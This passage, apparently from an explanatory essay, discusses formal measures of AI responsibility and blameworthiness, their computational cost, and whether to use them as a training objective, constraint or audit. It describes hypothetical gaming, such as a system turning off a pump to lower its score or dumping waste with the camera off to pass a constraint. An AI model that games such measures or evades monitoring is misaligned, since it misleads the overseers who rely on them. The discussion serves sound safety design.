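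If λ = 5, the first car brakes whatever the second does, because braking saves it at least 5 × 0.48 = 2.4. The second car then saves only 5 × 0.08 = 0.4 by braking, so it drives on. Neither car can do better by changing its strategy alone, and the risk of a crash is 20% instead of the 12% it would be if both braked. The second car will brake only if λ is above 12.5. In effect, λ is the weight given to crashes, and the definition of responsibility doesn't determine its value.

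### How hard the calculations are

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also estimate how long these calculations take. A calculation takes "polynomial" time if its running time grows like a fixed power of the size of the problem, which computer scientists usually regard as manageable.

| Calculation | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Degree of blameworthiness | Polynomial in the number of causal settings and acts |
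| Whether an act is part of an actual cause | Complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP |
| Whether an agent intends an outcome | Conjectured to be equally hard, but polynomial if only a few outcomes matter |

The reduction in the last row can be very large. A model with 100 outcome variables has about 10³⁰ sets of variables that might explain an act, but if no more than three outcomes matter to the agent at once, fewer than 170,000 sets need checking.

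The first row is less reassuring than it looks, because just thirty unknown yes-or-no facts give about a billion settings. A system would probably have to estimate δ from a random sample of settings, and Sahbane and colleagues suggest sampling for their deception check too. Beckers' degree is harder to compute than δ because it also requires the probability that an act causes the outcome, so the system has to look for causes in each setting.

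Mu and Najib prove that a computer can calculate their shares, and find stable strategies for certain kinds of goals, using memory polynomial in the size of the problem, though it may still take exponential time. To calculate one agent's share, their method goes through every group of the other agents, which is more than 500,000 groups if there are 20 agents in total.

Other recent work tries to make such reasoning practical. De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2025) connect responsibility to methods for automatically constructing strategies that meet a specification, and give algorithms for anticipating responsibility and for attributing it afterwards. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) presents a logic for expressing a group's responsibility for taking a risk, with an efficient procedure for checking such claims against a given model.

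### Objective, constraint or audit

Training requires a vast number of evaluations, so only a measure that takes little compute, such as an estimate of δ, is likely to work as a training objective. Gaming is also most likely in this use, because training reinforces whatever lowers the score, including turning off the pump. Because the objective trades responsibility against reward, a system will accept some harm if the reward is high enough, as the second car does.

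A constraint avoids that trade by ruling out any plan that scores above a limit. But it can rule out every option, as in the trolley problem, so designers need to specify what the system should do then. A constraint can also be gamed, because a system that searches for the cheapest permitted plan will find any harmful ones that score below the limit, such as dumping with the camera off.

Auditors work too late to prevent the harm, but they know what happened and can look for the actual cause. Because they have only one case to examine, they can use a slow calculation. They can also compare what the system claimed to believe with the evidence it had. Investigations of failed agent teams and of the 2026 intrusions already do parts of this.

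An audit is also harder to game, as long as its results don't feed back into training. If developers retrain a system until it passes, the audit becomes a slower training objective. It therefore seems best to train a system against harm itself and keep the measures of causation and blameworthiness for audits. Constraints seem best kept for a few wrongs that designers can define precisely, such as deception about a named fact. Developers could still act on an audit's findings by fixing the cause, for example by taking the pump out of the system's control, without rewarding the system for a better score.
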